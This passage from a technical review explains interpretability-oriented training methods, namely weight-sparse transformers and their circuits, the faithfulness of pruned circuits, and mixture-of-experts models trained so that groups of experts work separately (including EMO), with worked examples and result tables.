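A clusterability loss weakens the connections between groups but leaves the connections inside each group dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all weights are exactly zero, without choosing groups in advance. When a unit has only a few connections, a researcher can follow all of them. The resulting circuits are much smaller than those in ordinary models. But training them is so inefficient that Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

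### Keeping only the largest weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2, usually with 8 layers and a residual stream of width 2,048, and are trained on Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

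A removed connection can return, because training still computes a gradient for every zero weight and restores the weight if a single step makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest one kept. Training starts with all the weights and gradually lowers the fraction kept, usually over the first half of the run, which gives useful connections time to emerge.

The design also allows at most a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be non-zero. A separate dense table predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

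### Finding the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because ".add" follows a set and "+=" follows a string. In a third, the correct token depends on whether a line began with "for" or "while".

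They describe a circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is a feed-forward unit, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, they attach an on-off switch to every node and train the switches, but not the model, to minimise

task loss + k × number of nodes left on

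where k sets the price of a node. A node that is off keeps its average activation over the training text. Because a switch jumps from off to on, it has no useful gradient, so the search substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. The standard target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

A circuit that reaches the target is sufficient for the task. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues fixed the circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the model intact, which caused performance on the task to collapse.

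They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Their main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models. For example, a dense circuit in which ten units each read the same ten channels has 100 edges, while a sparse circuit with the same nodes has 20 if each unit reads only two channels. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to follow, but the factor of 16 doesn't mean that the dense model used 16 times as many units.

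### How a model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two units in the first feed-forward layer take the embedding of the opening quotation mark as input. One detects quotation marks and is positive for both single and double marks. The other classifies them and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

In layer 10, an attention head uses the detector as its key, which determines where the head attends, and the classifier as its value, which is what the head copies. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the attention score. If the detector gives the opening mark a score of 8 and the other 19 tokens a score of 0, the mark receives 2,981 / (2,981 + 19), or 99.4%, of the attention. The head then copies a positive or negative number to the end of the string, and the sign determines which mark the model predicts.

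This account matches the count of nine edges. Each of the two units reads two channels and writes to one, the key and the value read one channel each, and the head writes to one. The two units and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, so 32 are not used for this task.

Gao and colleagues tested their understanding of the bracket-counting circuit on new inputs. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in 10, so a long nested list should look like a short flat one. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar capability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a small circuit with a low loss, because the explanation predicted a mistake that the task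 data did not contain.

The other circuits are harder to isolate. The main channels for counting brackets have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and those for tracking a variable's type have 100. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace either circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

### What readable circuits cost

In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but prediction worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and prediction better. The wider model has more possible places for each connection, and each unit has fewer connections on average.

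This improvement has not yet carried over to large models. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, still lists this as a challenge. Longer training doesn't solve the problem, because it improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. This is partly because an H100 graphics processor multiplies solid blocks of numbers about 16 times faster than it does other arithmetic, and a sparse model's weights are too scattered to form such blocks. Training also computes gradients for all the missing connections, and many units stop responding to anything. Better software could recover some of the lost efficiency, but Gao and colleagues argue that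 even purpose-built chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones.

Decorrelation is far cheaper. Oskin's penalty adds some computation during training and none afterwards, and it had no clear cost in prediction.

### Whether a pruned circuit matches the model

Pruning selects for a small set of nodes that gives the right answers, but the complete model may get them in a different way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this by training sparse models on short stories. The finding that sparse models have smaller circuits largely replicated, even when circuit size was measured in nodes. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two pronoun tasks, but only some did on a third task about question marks.

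Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task: predicting "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore build a behaviour from parts that the model uses for something else.

Another test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose a pronoun for the first person. In the sentences used for pruning, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. That shortcut always fails when both people have the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on these same-gender sentences, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that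 scored close to zero. Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. One node, for example, distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

Most of Drori's circuits come from a more permissive procedure, which sets removed nodes to zero instead of their average. Drori suggests that using averages might give more faithful but larger circuits, with around 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. The necessity test by Gao and colleagues also gives the circuits some support, since it shows that the complete model depends on their nodes, but it can't show that the nodes do the same job before and after pruning. The bracket circuit has better support because its prediction held in the complete model. Drori objects to the pruning method, which doesn't settle how interpretable the sparse models themselves are.

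### Interpreting single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, interpreted individual weights without pruning. They set one weight to zero, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to describe what those places had in common. Each description was a short program that marks the tokens where the weight should matter. They scored up to 100 candidate programs per weight and kept the best.

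The score depends on how much of the damage disappears when the weight is active only at the marked tokens:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The inverse is calculated like recovery, but with the weight active everywhere except at the marked tokens. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, so the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the description marks no more than half the text. For example, the description of one weight as mattering only at the words "import" and "from" has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A description that marked a random 40% of tokens would score only about 0.4.

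The study included two dense controls, one with the same architecture and training text as Drori's sparse model. The last column below counts a weight only if its description passes reliably across ten new pieces of text.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Passes reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
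| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, the sparse model's pass rate is 21% and the matching dense model's is 13%, so reporting the 21% without controls would overstate the result. On the strictest test, the sparse model's pass rate is more than six times the dense model's. Some of this difference may arise because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one has an effect too small to describe reliably. The sparse models also did better among weights of similar impact, although the dense models had few high-impact weights to compare.

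The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call the zero weights trivially interpretable and conclude that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have an explanation. In a model where 99% of the weights are zero, that would be true even if nobody understood any of the nonzero ones. In the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the strictest test.

Some of those failures come from the limits of the descriptions, most of which only check for particular tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when its description could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when the description could also refer to the previous eight tokens. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

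A unit's weights can show detail that a single label for the unit leaves out. One unit in the code model responds to numbers, and some of its nine inputs matter for single digits while others matter for two-digit or three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, one unit responds to speech verbs such as "whispered". Some of its inputs activate it on those verbs, and others suppress it on "thought" and "believed".

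### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a special model is a downside of the approach, but one worth accepting because the circuits are so clean. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way to avoid this training.

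Gao and colleagues made a first attempt with bridges, which translate between a dense model and a sparse one trained to match it. A bridge before each attention and feed-forward layer can convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, or the reverse. Training penalises translation errors. It also runs hybrid models, which use one model's early layers and the other's later layers, and penalises differences between their predictions and the dense model's.

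In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's quotation-mark classifier from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change, meant to make a line beginning with "return" look like one beginning with "while", raised the probability of a colon, but by a smaller amount. These two hand-picked examples in four-layer models show that a sparse channel can identify a useful direction in a dense model, but the dense model could compute that direction with a different circuit.

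*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the dense model's own weights, approximating each weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each coordinate between A and B depends on a few inputs and affects a few outputs, and researchers can ablate it like an ordinary unit. The fit prioritizes the activity patterns that the model actually produces.

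Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small this way gave a prediction loss of 3.90. Training the remaining non-zero values reduced it to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained sparse from the start with the same number of non-zero weights. The conversion took 20.6 million tokens, and the sparse training took 2.9 billion. The first figure excludes the tokens used to train GPT-2 originally, which doesn't matter if the model already exists. Both versions kept about a third of the weights, so they are much denser than the sparsest OpenAI models. Because of the additional training, the circuits belong to a close substitute for GPT-2, not to GPT-2 itself.

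The method also worked on one matrix of the far larger Qwen3.5-27B, where its circuits needed fewer edges than those of rival methods. In GPT-2, exact factorisations with dense factors needed more edges than those with sparse factors, so the benefit comes from sparsity and not just from splitting a matrix in two.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with ordinary dense weights, but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 units in each feed-forward layer to be active at a time. When they trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense unit combined about 150 of the sparse units. This is direct evidence that compression can produce polysemantic units, at least in a small model.

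Dense models may not always need special training to have small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 feed-forward units were enough to control how an ordinary dense model matches verbs to their subjects. The string-closing circuit has only two units, but it performs a different task.

It is also difficult to tell whether a sparse and a dense model share a circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained both kinds of model to write steps of simple logical proofs. The ten most important attention heads in each model seemed to overlap by 0.67 (shared heads divided by all heads in either set). But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by the heads' position in the list. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. This low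 overlap doesn't rule out a common algorithm, because the same function can end up in differently numbered heads when two models are trained separately.

### Opposite effects on fan-in

Weight sparsity and decorrelation both narrow a model's circuits, but in different ways. Sparsity lowers both fan-in and fan-out. In a layer with 2,048 input channels and 8,192 units, for example, keeping 1% of the weights leaves each unit with about 20 inputs and each channel connected to about 82 units, on average. Oskin's penalty lowered fan-out but raised fan-in from about 2 to 15.

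The two fan-in figures measure different quantities. In a sparse model, fan-in is the number of non-zero weights into a unit. Oskin counted the concepts, tokens and other signals needed to reconstruct what a unit responds to. A unit with 768 non-zero weights could respond to just one concept, and a unit with four could take input from channels that each mix several concepts. Even so, sparsity gives a researcher a short list of connections to check when explaining why a unit fired, whereas decorrelation mainly shortens the list of later units that an edit might affect.

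Units can be readable without either restriction on wiring. In the model by Korznikov and colleagues, each unit can take input from all 256 coordinates of the residual stream. Given a description of a unit, a language model was right 87% of the time about which passages activated it, compared with 61% for units in a dense model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. Limiting how many units are active may achieve some of what Gao and colleagues achieved by limiting connections.

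Sparsity and decorrelation also affect reuse differently. Limiting the number of connections encourages sharing and discourages duplicates, because one shared royalty detector needs far fewer connections than twenty separate ones. The penalty on wiring length in brain-inspired training had a similar effect. But the limit applies to a whole matrix, so one channel can still have hundreds of outgoing connections if others have few.

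There is little evidence on how much sparse models reuse their parts. Gao and colleagues report that concepts are often spread over several nodes that also serve other tasks, though much less than in dense models. They don't report how much the circuits for their 20 tasks overlap. The string-closing circuit doesn't use 32 of the edges around it, which suggests that its parts have other uses, and some of its nodes respond to more than one thing across the full range of code. Li and Subramani's specificity test, applied to a sparse model, would show whether removing one task's circuit harms performance on the other tasks.

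The closest measurement comes from proof-writing models, in which Sheng and Fu compared circuits for single rules, such as proving "p and q", with circuits for combinations, such as proving "(p and q) or r". In the two training conditions that handled combinations best, 66% and 84% of the nodes in a combination's circuit also appeared in the circuits for its separate rules. In a model with 75% of its weights set to zero, removing the nodes found only in the combination's circuit cut accuracy on combinations from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%. The model seems to reuse the parts for each rule and add others to combine them. However, the overlap figures are averages over models ranging from fully dense to 90% sparse, so they don't indicate whether sparsity increases or reduces reuse.

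## Training experts that can work separately

Weight sparsity permanently removes most of a model's connections. A mixture-of-experts model keeps its connections, but splits each feed-forward layer into small networks called experts and uses a router to activate only a few of them for each token. If each expert held one subject, a hospital could load only the medical experts, and a researcher tracing a medical answer would have fewer units to search. Ordinary training doesn't divide the experts this way. To change this, researchers have tried penalising experts whose outputs resemble each other, and making all the tokens of a document share a limited set of experts. So far only the second method has produced groups of experts that work well without the rest.

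### Routing and load balancing

For each token, the router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix to get one score per expert, and turns the scores into probabilities p₁ to p_n. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their weighted outputs:

output = sum over selected experts of p_i × E_i(x)

Some designs add a shared expert that runs on every token. Because most experts stay idle, developers can add many more parameters without adding much computation per token.

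Without further guidance, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers prevent this with a load-balancing loss:

balance = n × sum over experts of f_i × P_i

Here f_i is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives and P_i is its average probability. With four experts and one active per token, the loss is 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1 if each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and of the probability. If one expert gets 70% of both and the others get 10% each, the loss is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08. Because f_i comes from counting tokens, it has no gradient, so training lowers the loss by reducing P_i for the busiest experts.

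### Why one subject spreads over many experts

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents by how a standard model routed them to experts. The groups corresponded to word types such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A text on any subject contains all of these, so its tokens scatter across the experts. If each token used a random 8 of 127 experts, just fifty tokens would together use about 96% of the experts.

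*The Expert Strikes Back* finds more specific roles. It labels hundreds of experts automatically and concludes that they perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) report that a single expert usually has several unrelated roles. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predict when the router selects a given expert, then sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert were devoted to one subject, its 20 features would fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The actual average was 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so experts have some theme but are closer to a random collection than to a single subject.

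Lasy and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, just as rare features can share directions in superposition. The other is load balancing. If a batch contains only a few subjects, using the experts evenly requires sending tokens on the same subject to many of them. OLMoE's batches hold 4 million tokens, which must cover many subjects, but Wang and colleagues point out that developers usually compute the balancing loss separately on each processor's part of the batch. Each part contains only a few documents.

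The effect can reinforce itself. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that balancing gives experts tokens that don't suit them, so different experts receive similar training and become more alike. The router then has less basis for choosing between them and spreads tokens still more evenly.

Different subjects rely on partly different units within the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every unit in six models by how much it adds to the residual stream, including the router's weight, and took the top 6.25% for each kind of text, such as medicine, mathematics or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these units, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Between 13% and 23% of the experts held 66–83% of the units that mattered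 for only one kind. An expert can therefore be partly specialised in medicine while doing most of its work on other text, which helps explain why some studies report specialised experts and others find none.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing results from the geometry of the model's internal vectors, and that there is no reason to expect this geometry to match human categories unless training includes an explicit objective to make it do so.

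### Penalising overlap between experts

Training experts to have orthogonal weights does not guarantee that their outputs will differ, as with individual units. Suppose expert 1 leaves a two-number input unchanged, and expert 2 keeps the first number and flips the sign of the second. Their weights, written as lists, are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, −1), which are orthogonal. Yet both experts output (1, 0) when the input is (1, 0).

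Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, tried such a penalty while training a model of about 130 million parameters with eight experts per layer. The squared cosine between the outputs of the two selected experts stayed near 0.57 at every penalty strength. Perplexity improved by 0.9% on one dataset, worsened by 0.9% on another and varied too much to judge on a third. The experiment is a weak test of the penalty because the weights had almost no overlap to remove. Their average squared cosine was 0.0005 at the start of the comparison, so at the strength Kim used for most tests, the penalty added only about 0.00002 per layer to the loss. The more useful finding is that the outputs overlapped heavily even though the weights were nearly perpendicular, which means that a penalty has to act on outputs directly.

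Guo and colleagues do this. If y_a and y_b are the outputs of two experts that the router selected for the same token, their orthogonality loss adds

‖ (y_a · y_b) / (y_b · y_b + ε) × y_b ‖²

for every ordered pair, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is the squared length of the part of y_a that points along y_b, which is close to |y_a|² × cos²(y_a, y_b). It is zero when the outputs are perpendicular. For y_a = (2, 0) and y_b = (1, 1), the two orders contribute 2 and 1, for a total of 3. Halving both outputs cuts the total to 0.75 without changing the angle between them, so experts can lower this loss just by producing smaller outputs. DeCov's covariance penalty has the same loophole.

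A companion loss acts on the router. If s_ij is the weight that token i gives to expert j, and m_j is that expert's average weight over the batch, the variance loss is

−(1/n) × sum over tokens and experts of (s_ij − m_j)²

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the routing weights vary more between tokens. With two tokens and two experts, weights of (0.5, 0.5) for both tokens give a loss of zero. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) for one token and (0.1, 0.9) for the other give a loss of −0.32, and each expert still has an average weight of 0.5, so routing can become more decisive while the load stays even. If both tokens have weights of (0.9, 0.1), the loss is again zero because the weights don't vary between tokens.

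### Results in fine-tuning and pretraining

Guo and colleagues tested their two losses only in fine-tuning. They used LoRA on three models of about 16 billion parameters, with 6,000 examples for each of eleven benchmarks. Overlap between experts fell by up to 45%, and the variance of routing weights rose by more than 150%. The method beat fine-tuning with ordinary load balancing in 32 of 33 comparisons. Average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 32.9% in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, from 34.5% to 39.5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 44.3% to 48.7% in Moonlight. Some of this gain may come from undoing the harm of load balancing, since dropping the balancing loss alone also improved accuracy.

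A second group, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), got smaller gains from the same losses. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* reports average improvements of 0.9 and 0.8 points over eight benchmarks for two of the same models. Lower starting scores may have left more room for improvement in the earlier study, where DeepSeek-V2-Lite with ordinary load balancing got 33% on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, compared with 54% in this one.

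Hu and colleagues propose two losses. The first is the squared cosine between the internal activations of experts working on the same token, which experts can't lower just by shrinking their outputs. It also makes the experts' training updates less similar, because for a single token the cosine between the gradients of their second matrices equals the cosine between their activations. The second loss rewards consistent paths through the model. If a token has probability 0.6 for an expert in one layer and 0.5 for an expert in the next, that path has strength 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and training strengthens the strongest paths.

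However, the first loss compares each unit in one expert with the unit at the same position in another, and the order of units inside an expert is arbitrary. Suppose two experts each have one unit for kings and one for queens, listed in opposite orders. On the word "king" their activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, although the experts may produce identical outputs. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the experts do different things. Losses that compare the experts' outputs avoid this problem.

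The third study, *Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE* (Qiao and Mahdavi, 2026), adds small LoRA experts to the attention layers of ordinary dense models. It penalises the average squared cosine between the outputs of all pairs of experts, including experts the router did not select.

| Study | Stage | Main comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
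| Guo and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Average accuracy on 11 benchmarks | +4.4 to +8.1 points |
| Hu and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Average accuracy on 8 benchmarks | +3.8 to +4.6 points |
| Qiao and Mahdavi | Fine-tuning | Average accuracy on 8 benchmarks, orthogonality loss alone | +0.5 points |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Perplexity, six models | 0.9% to 2.1% lower |

There is less evidence from pretraining than from fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes in two designs, and their losses lowered perplexity in all six, for instance from 14.01 to 13.75 in the smallest. Their headline improvement of up to 2.7% compares a model that also has the z-loss, a standard penalty on large router scores, with one that doesn't. When both models have it, the improvement is 0.7% to 1.3%. The orthogonality and variance losses from 2025 did worse than load balancing alone in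 all six pretraining comparisons, raising perplexity by 1.5% to 2.6%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the variance loss, which pushes routing to be more varied, but they tested the two losses together, so the orthogonality loss may also have contributed.

In Qiao and Mahdavi's experiments, the experts overlapped little even without the penalty. The squared cosine between selected experts averaged between 0.02 and 0.05, and the penalty reduced it by 4.9% to 17.3%, in one case from 0.046 to 0.038. On Llama-2-7B, the full version of the method scored 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than the strongest rival method, but average scores varied by more than a point between random seeds. Qiao and Mahdavi acknowledge that separate outputs don't establish that each expert has its own task.

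### Why different experts may still need each other

An orthogonality loss compares the experts that process the same token. It has no term for which experts process the other tokens in the document. A model could have separate experts for nouns, prepositions and punctuation, all with perpendicular outputs, and still need all of them to process a paragraph about kidneys. The variance loss would also be low, because the router would assign each token decisively and spread the load evenly across experts.

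Greater diversity could even make experts harder to use alone. A developer can delete one of two nearly identical experts and lose little, but deleting one does more damage once training has made them different, because each supplies something the other lacks. An and colleagues likewise found that more attention heads mattered after training had pushed them apart. A group of experts can work separately only if it covers everything a subject requires, including grammar and punctuation.

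### EMO: one pool of experts per document

EMO builds this requirement into pretraining. Wang and colleagues assume that a document's tokens mostly concern the same subject, so they restrict those tokens to one pool of experts, which can differ between documents. Unlike gradient routing, which uses labels to decide which weights learn a topic, EMO has the router form the groups of experts, and document boundaries are the only outside information.

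For each document, training averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens and puts the d experts with the highest averages in the pool. It then sets the probabilities of the other experts to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and picks each token's k experts as usual. Here is a three-token document in a model with four experts, a pool of two and one active expert per token:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Standard choice | EMO's choice |
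|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | A | A |
| Token 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 | D | B |
| Token 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A | A |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.18 | | |

Experts A and B have the highest averages, so they form the pool. A standard router would send token 2 to D. EMO sends it to B, whose probability rescales from 0.35 to 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.78, so B learns from the token instead of D. Over many documents, the experts in a pool learn to handle everything such documents contain.

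The average covers the whole document, including words after the one the model is predicting. The choice of pool can therefore give the model a faint hint about later text during training, and that hint isn't available when the model is in use.

The pool size used in training also matters. In a smaller experiment, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU when it ran with 32 experts, but only 33.6% with all 128 available, because it had adapted to one pool size. Wang and colleagues therefore draw the pool size d at random for each document, from 8 to the full number of routed experts. This raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128. The restriction is mild for most documents, since only about one in five gets a pool of 32 or fewer.

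Load balancing also had to change. Suppose a model has four experts, and one processor has a medical document that uses A and B equally while another has a legal document that uses C and D equally. If each processor computes the balancing loss from its own document, the loss is 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2, twice its value for even use, so training would push each document to use all four experts. EMO instead counts how often the model uses each expert across all the processors. Every expert then has a share of 0.25, and the loss on each processor is 4 × (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 1. The model can therefore use its experts equally overall without using all of them in every document. When Wang and colleagues used the usual loss, computed locally, it conflicted with the pool restriction and training became unstable.

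### How well EMO's experts work alone

The main model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and the router selects 8 per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate. They also trained a standard model of the same design on the same data.

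To make a smaller model for one subject, the researchers ran sample questions on that subject through EMO (between 103 and 1,427 for each subject area of MMLU), ranked each layer's experts by average probability and deleted all but the highest-ranked. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point when they kept 25% of the experts and by about 3 points when they kept 12.5%. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points in the same two cases. On MMLU, EMO scored 42.8% with all its experts, 41.4% with 32 and 39.9% with 16. These scores are modest, since guessing gives 25%, and a 3-point loss is about a sixth of the full model's margin over guessing. The full standard model scored 42.4%, so a 15-point loss would leave it barely better than guessing.

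In a separate test, a single question with worked examples was enough to select good experts. With randomly selected experts, EMO soon fell to chance performance. A more elaborate selection method helped the standard model when it kept many experts, but the model still did poorly when it kept few. This is good evidence that the difference between the models comes from training rather than the selection method. In a shorter run on 130 billion tokens, EMO's 32-expert subsets also did at least as well as a standard 32-expert model trained from scratch. Deleting experts saves memory but not computation per token, because the router still activates the same number of experts for each token.

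On MMLU's "other" category, which mixes unrelated subjects, EMO's subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch. The reported averages leave this category out, which is reasonable for a method meant for specific subjects. The poor result also suggests that the experts do specialize by subject.

Wang and colleagues say that the full model matches the standard one, but it scores lower on four of five test suites:

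| Test suite | Standard | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Scores on the same four suites were 0.3 to 1.8 points lower in the 130-billion-token run, so there is probably a small but real drop in performance. Its size is hard to estimate without repeated runs.

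EMO also groups tokens differently from the standard model. Its groups correspond to subjects such as health, US politics, and film and book reviews, and most tokens of a document fall into the same group. Among 24 kinds of web page, the patterns of expert use for any two kinds usually had a cosine similarity above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. Early layers showed little division by subject in either model. The first tokens of documents form their own group, presumably because the router has no context yet. By the second token, the model has usually settled into the pattern of expert use it keeps for the rest of the document.

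### Other ways to get separable experts

ModuleFormer, from 2023, has the same aim as EMO. Its loss maximises the mutual information between tokens and experts, which is high when each token's routing is concentrated on a few experts and the overall load is even. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it and found that it did no better than a standard mixture of experts, and that performance fell sharply once fewer than 40% of the experts remained. The likely reason also limits the variance loss. Routing all prepositions to one expert and all names to another gives high mutual information, but every document then depends on both experts.

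Branch-Train-MiX (2024) and FlexOlmo (2025) divide the training data into labelled subjects such as mathematics and code, train separate experts on each and merge them into one model. The experts can work alone because they are trained separately. Wang and colleagues object that this requires labels for the whole pretraining set, builds in people's choice of categories and makes it hard to handle a subject that fits none of them. These are arguments about design, and EMO's main experiments compare it with standard and dense models, not with Branch-Train-MiX or FlexOlmo. Fixed categories may still suit a developer who knows in advance which subject to isolate, since EMO isn't guaranteed to put that subject in its own group.

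Developers may also be able to add separability late in training. Wang and colleagues took the standard model after its first trillion tokens and applied the pool restriction only during the last 50 billion, about 5% of the training. Reducing this model to 32 experts lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, and reducing it to 16 lowered it by 6.9. These losses are larger than EMO's 1.4 and 2.9 points but far smaller than the standard model's. With all its experts, the late version scored 42.3% on MMLU and 13.0% on GSM8K, compared with 42.8% and 12.0% for EMO. The late restriction therefore looks like the better tradeoff for an existing model.

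It is less clear how much fine-tuning could do to make experts work separately. Zhou and colleagues ranked units by importance at successive checkpoints in three families of open models and compared the rankings. During pretraining the rankings kept shifting, with median correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, even where the ranking of whole experts looked stable. After pretraining the correlations were at least 0.997. Ordinary fine-tuning thus barely changes which units matter, and a loss added at that stage would have to reorganise a model whose rankings are already stable.

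### What separate experts reveal about circuits

EMO's deletion tests show that a group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but not that it is necessary. To remove biology, for example, a developer would have to delete the biology experts and check that the remaining ones can't answer biology questions. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups for gambling or adult content in children's products, but they didn't test this kind of removal. Because most training documents use large pools of experts, many experts outside the main group probably learn some biology too. The shared expert and the attention layers are also used for every subject.

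Experts trained to work separately may duplicate each other. Every pool has to handle punctuation and common grammar, and one shared expert may not be enough for that. If medical and legal pools each develop their own units for the same grammatical task, an editor changing how the model does that task has more copies to find. The clusterability loss similarly favors duplication between groups of units inside a dense layer. Nobody has measured how much duplication EMO contains.

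In a preliminary experiment relevant to editing, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-expert subset by itself and put it back into the full model in place of the original experts. The full model improved, but not to the level of the subset alone, perhaps because its router still sends some tokens to experts that were not fine-tuned.

A label such as "health" indicates when the model uses an expert, but not what the units inside the expert compute or how a circuit passes from one layer's experts to the next. Wang and colleagues suggest using such labels for monitoring. If a model answers a mathematics question with experts that normally handle creative writing, the mismatch could show an auditor where to start looking, but the auditor would still need to analyze the circuit.

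Units inside standard experts seem easier to interpret than units in dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* finds that the advantage grows as the router becomes more selective. It is smaller in Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, than in a Qwen3 model that activates about 6%. Units in OLMoE, which has 1 billion active parameters, were also easier to interpret than those in a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Part of the advantage may come from the method. For each concept, the researchers searched every expert in every layer and kept the best one, while a dense model has only one feed-forward network per layer to search. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, so the router had already sorted the tokens before the test.

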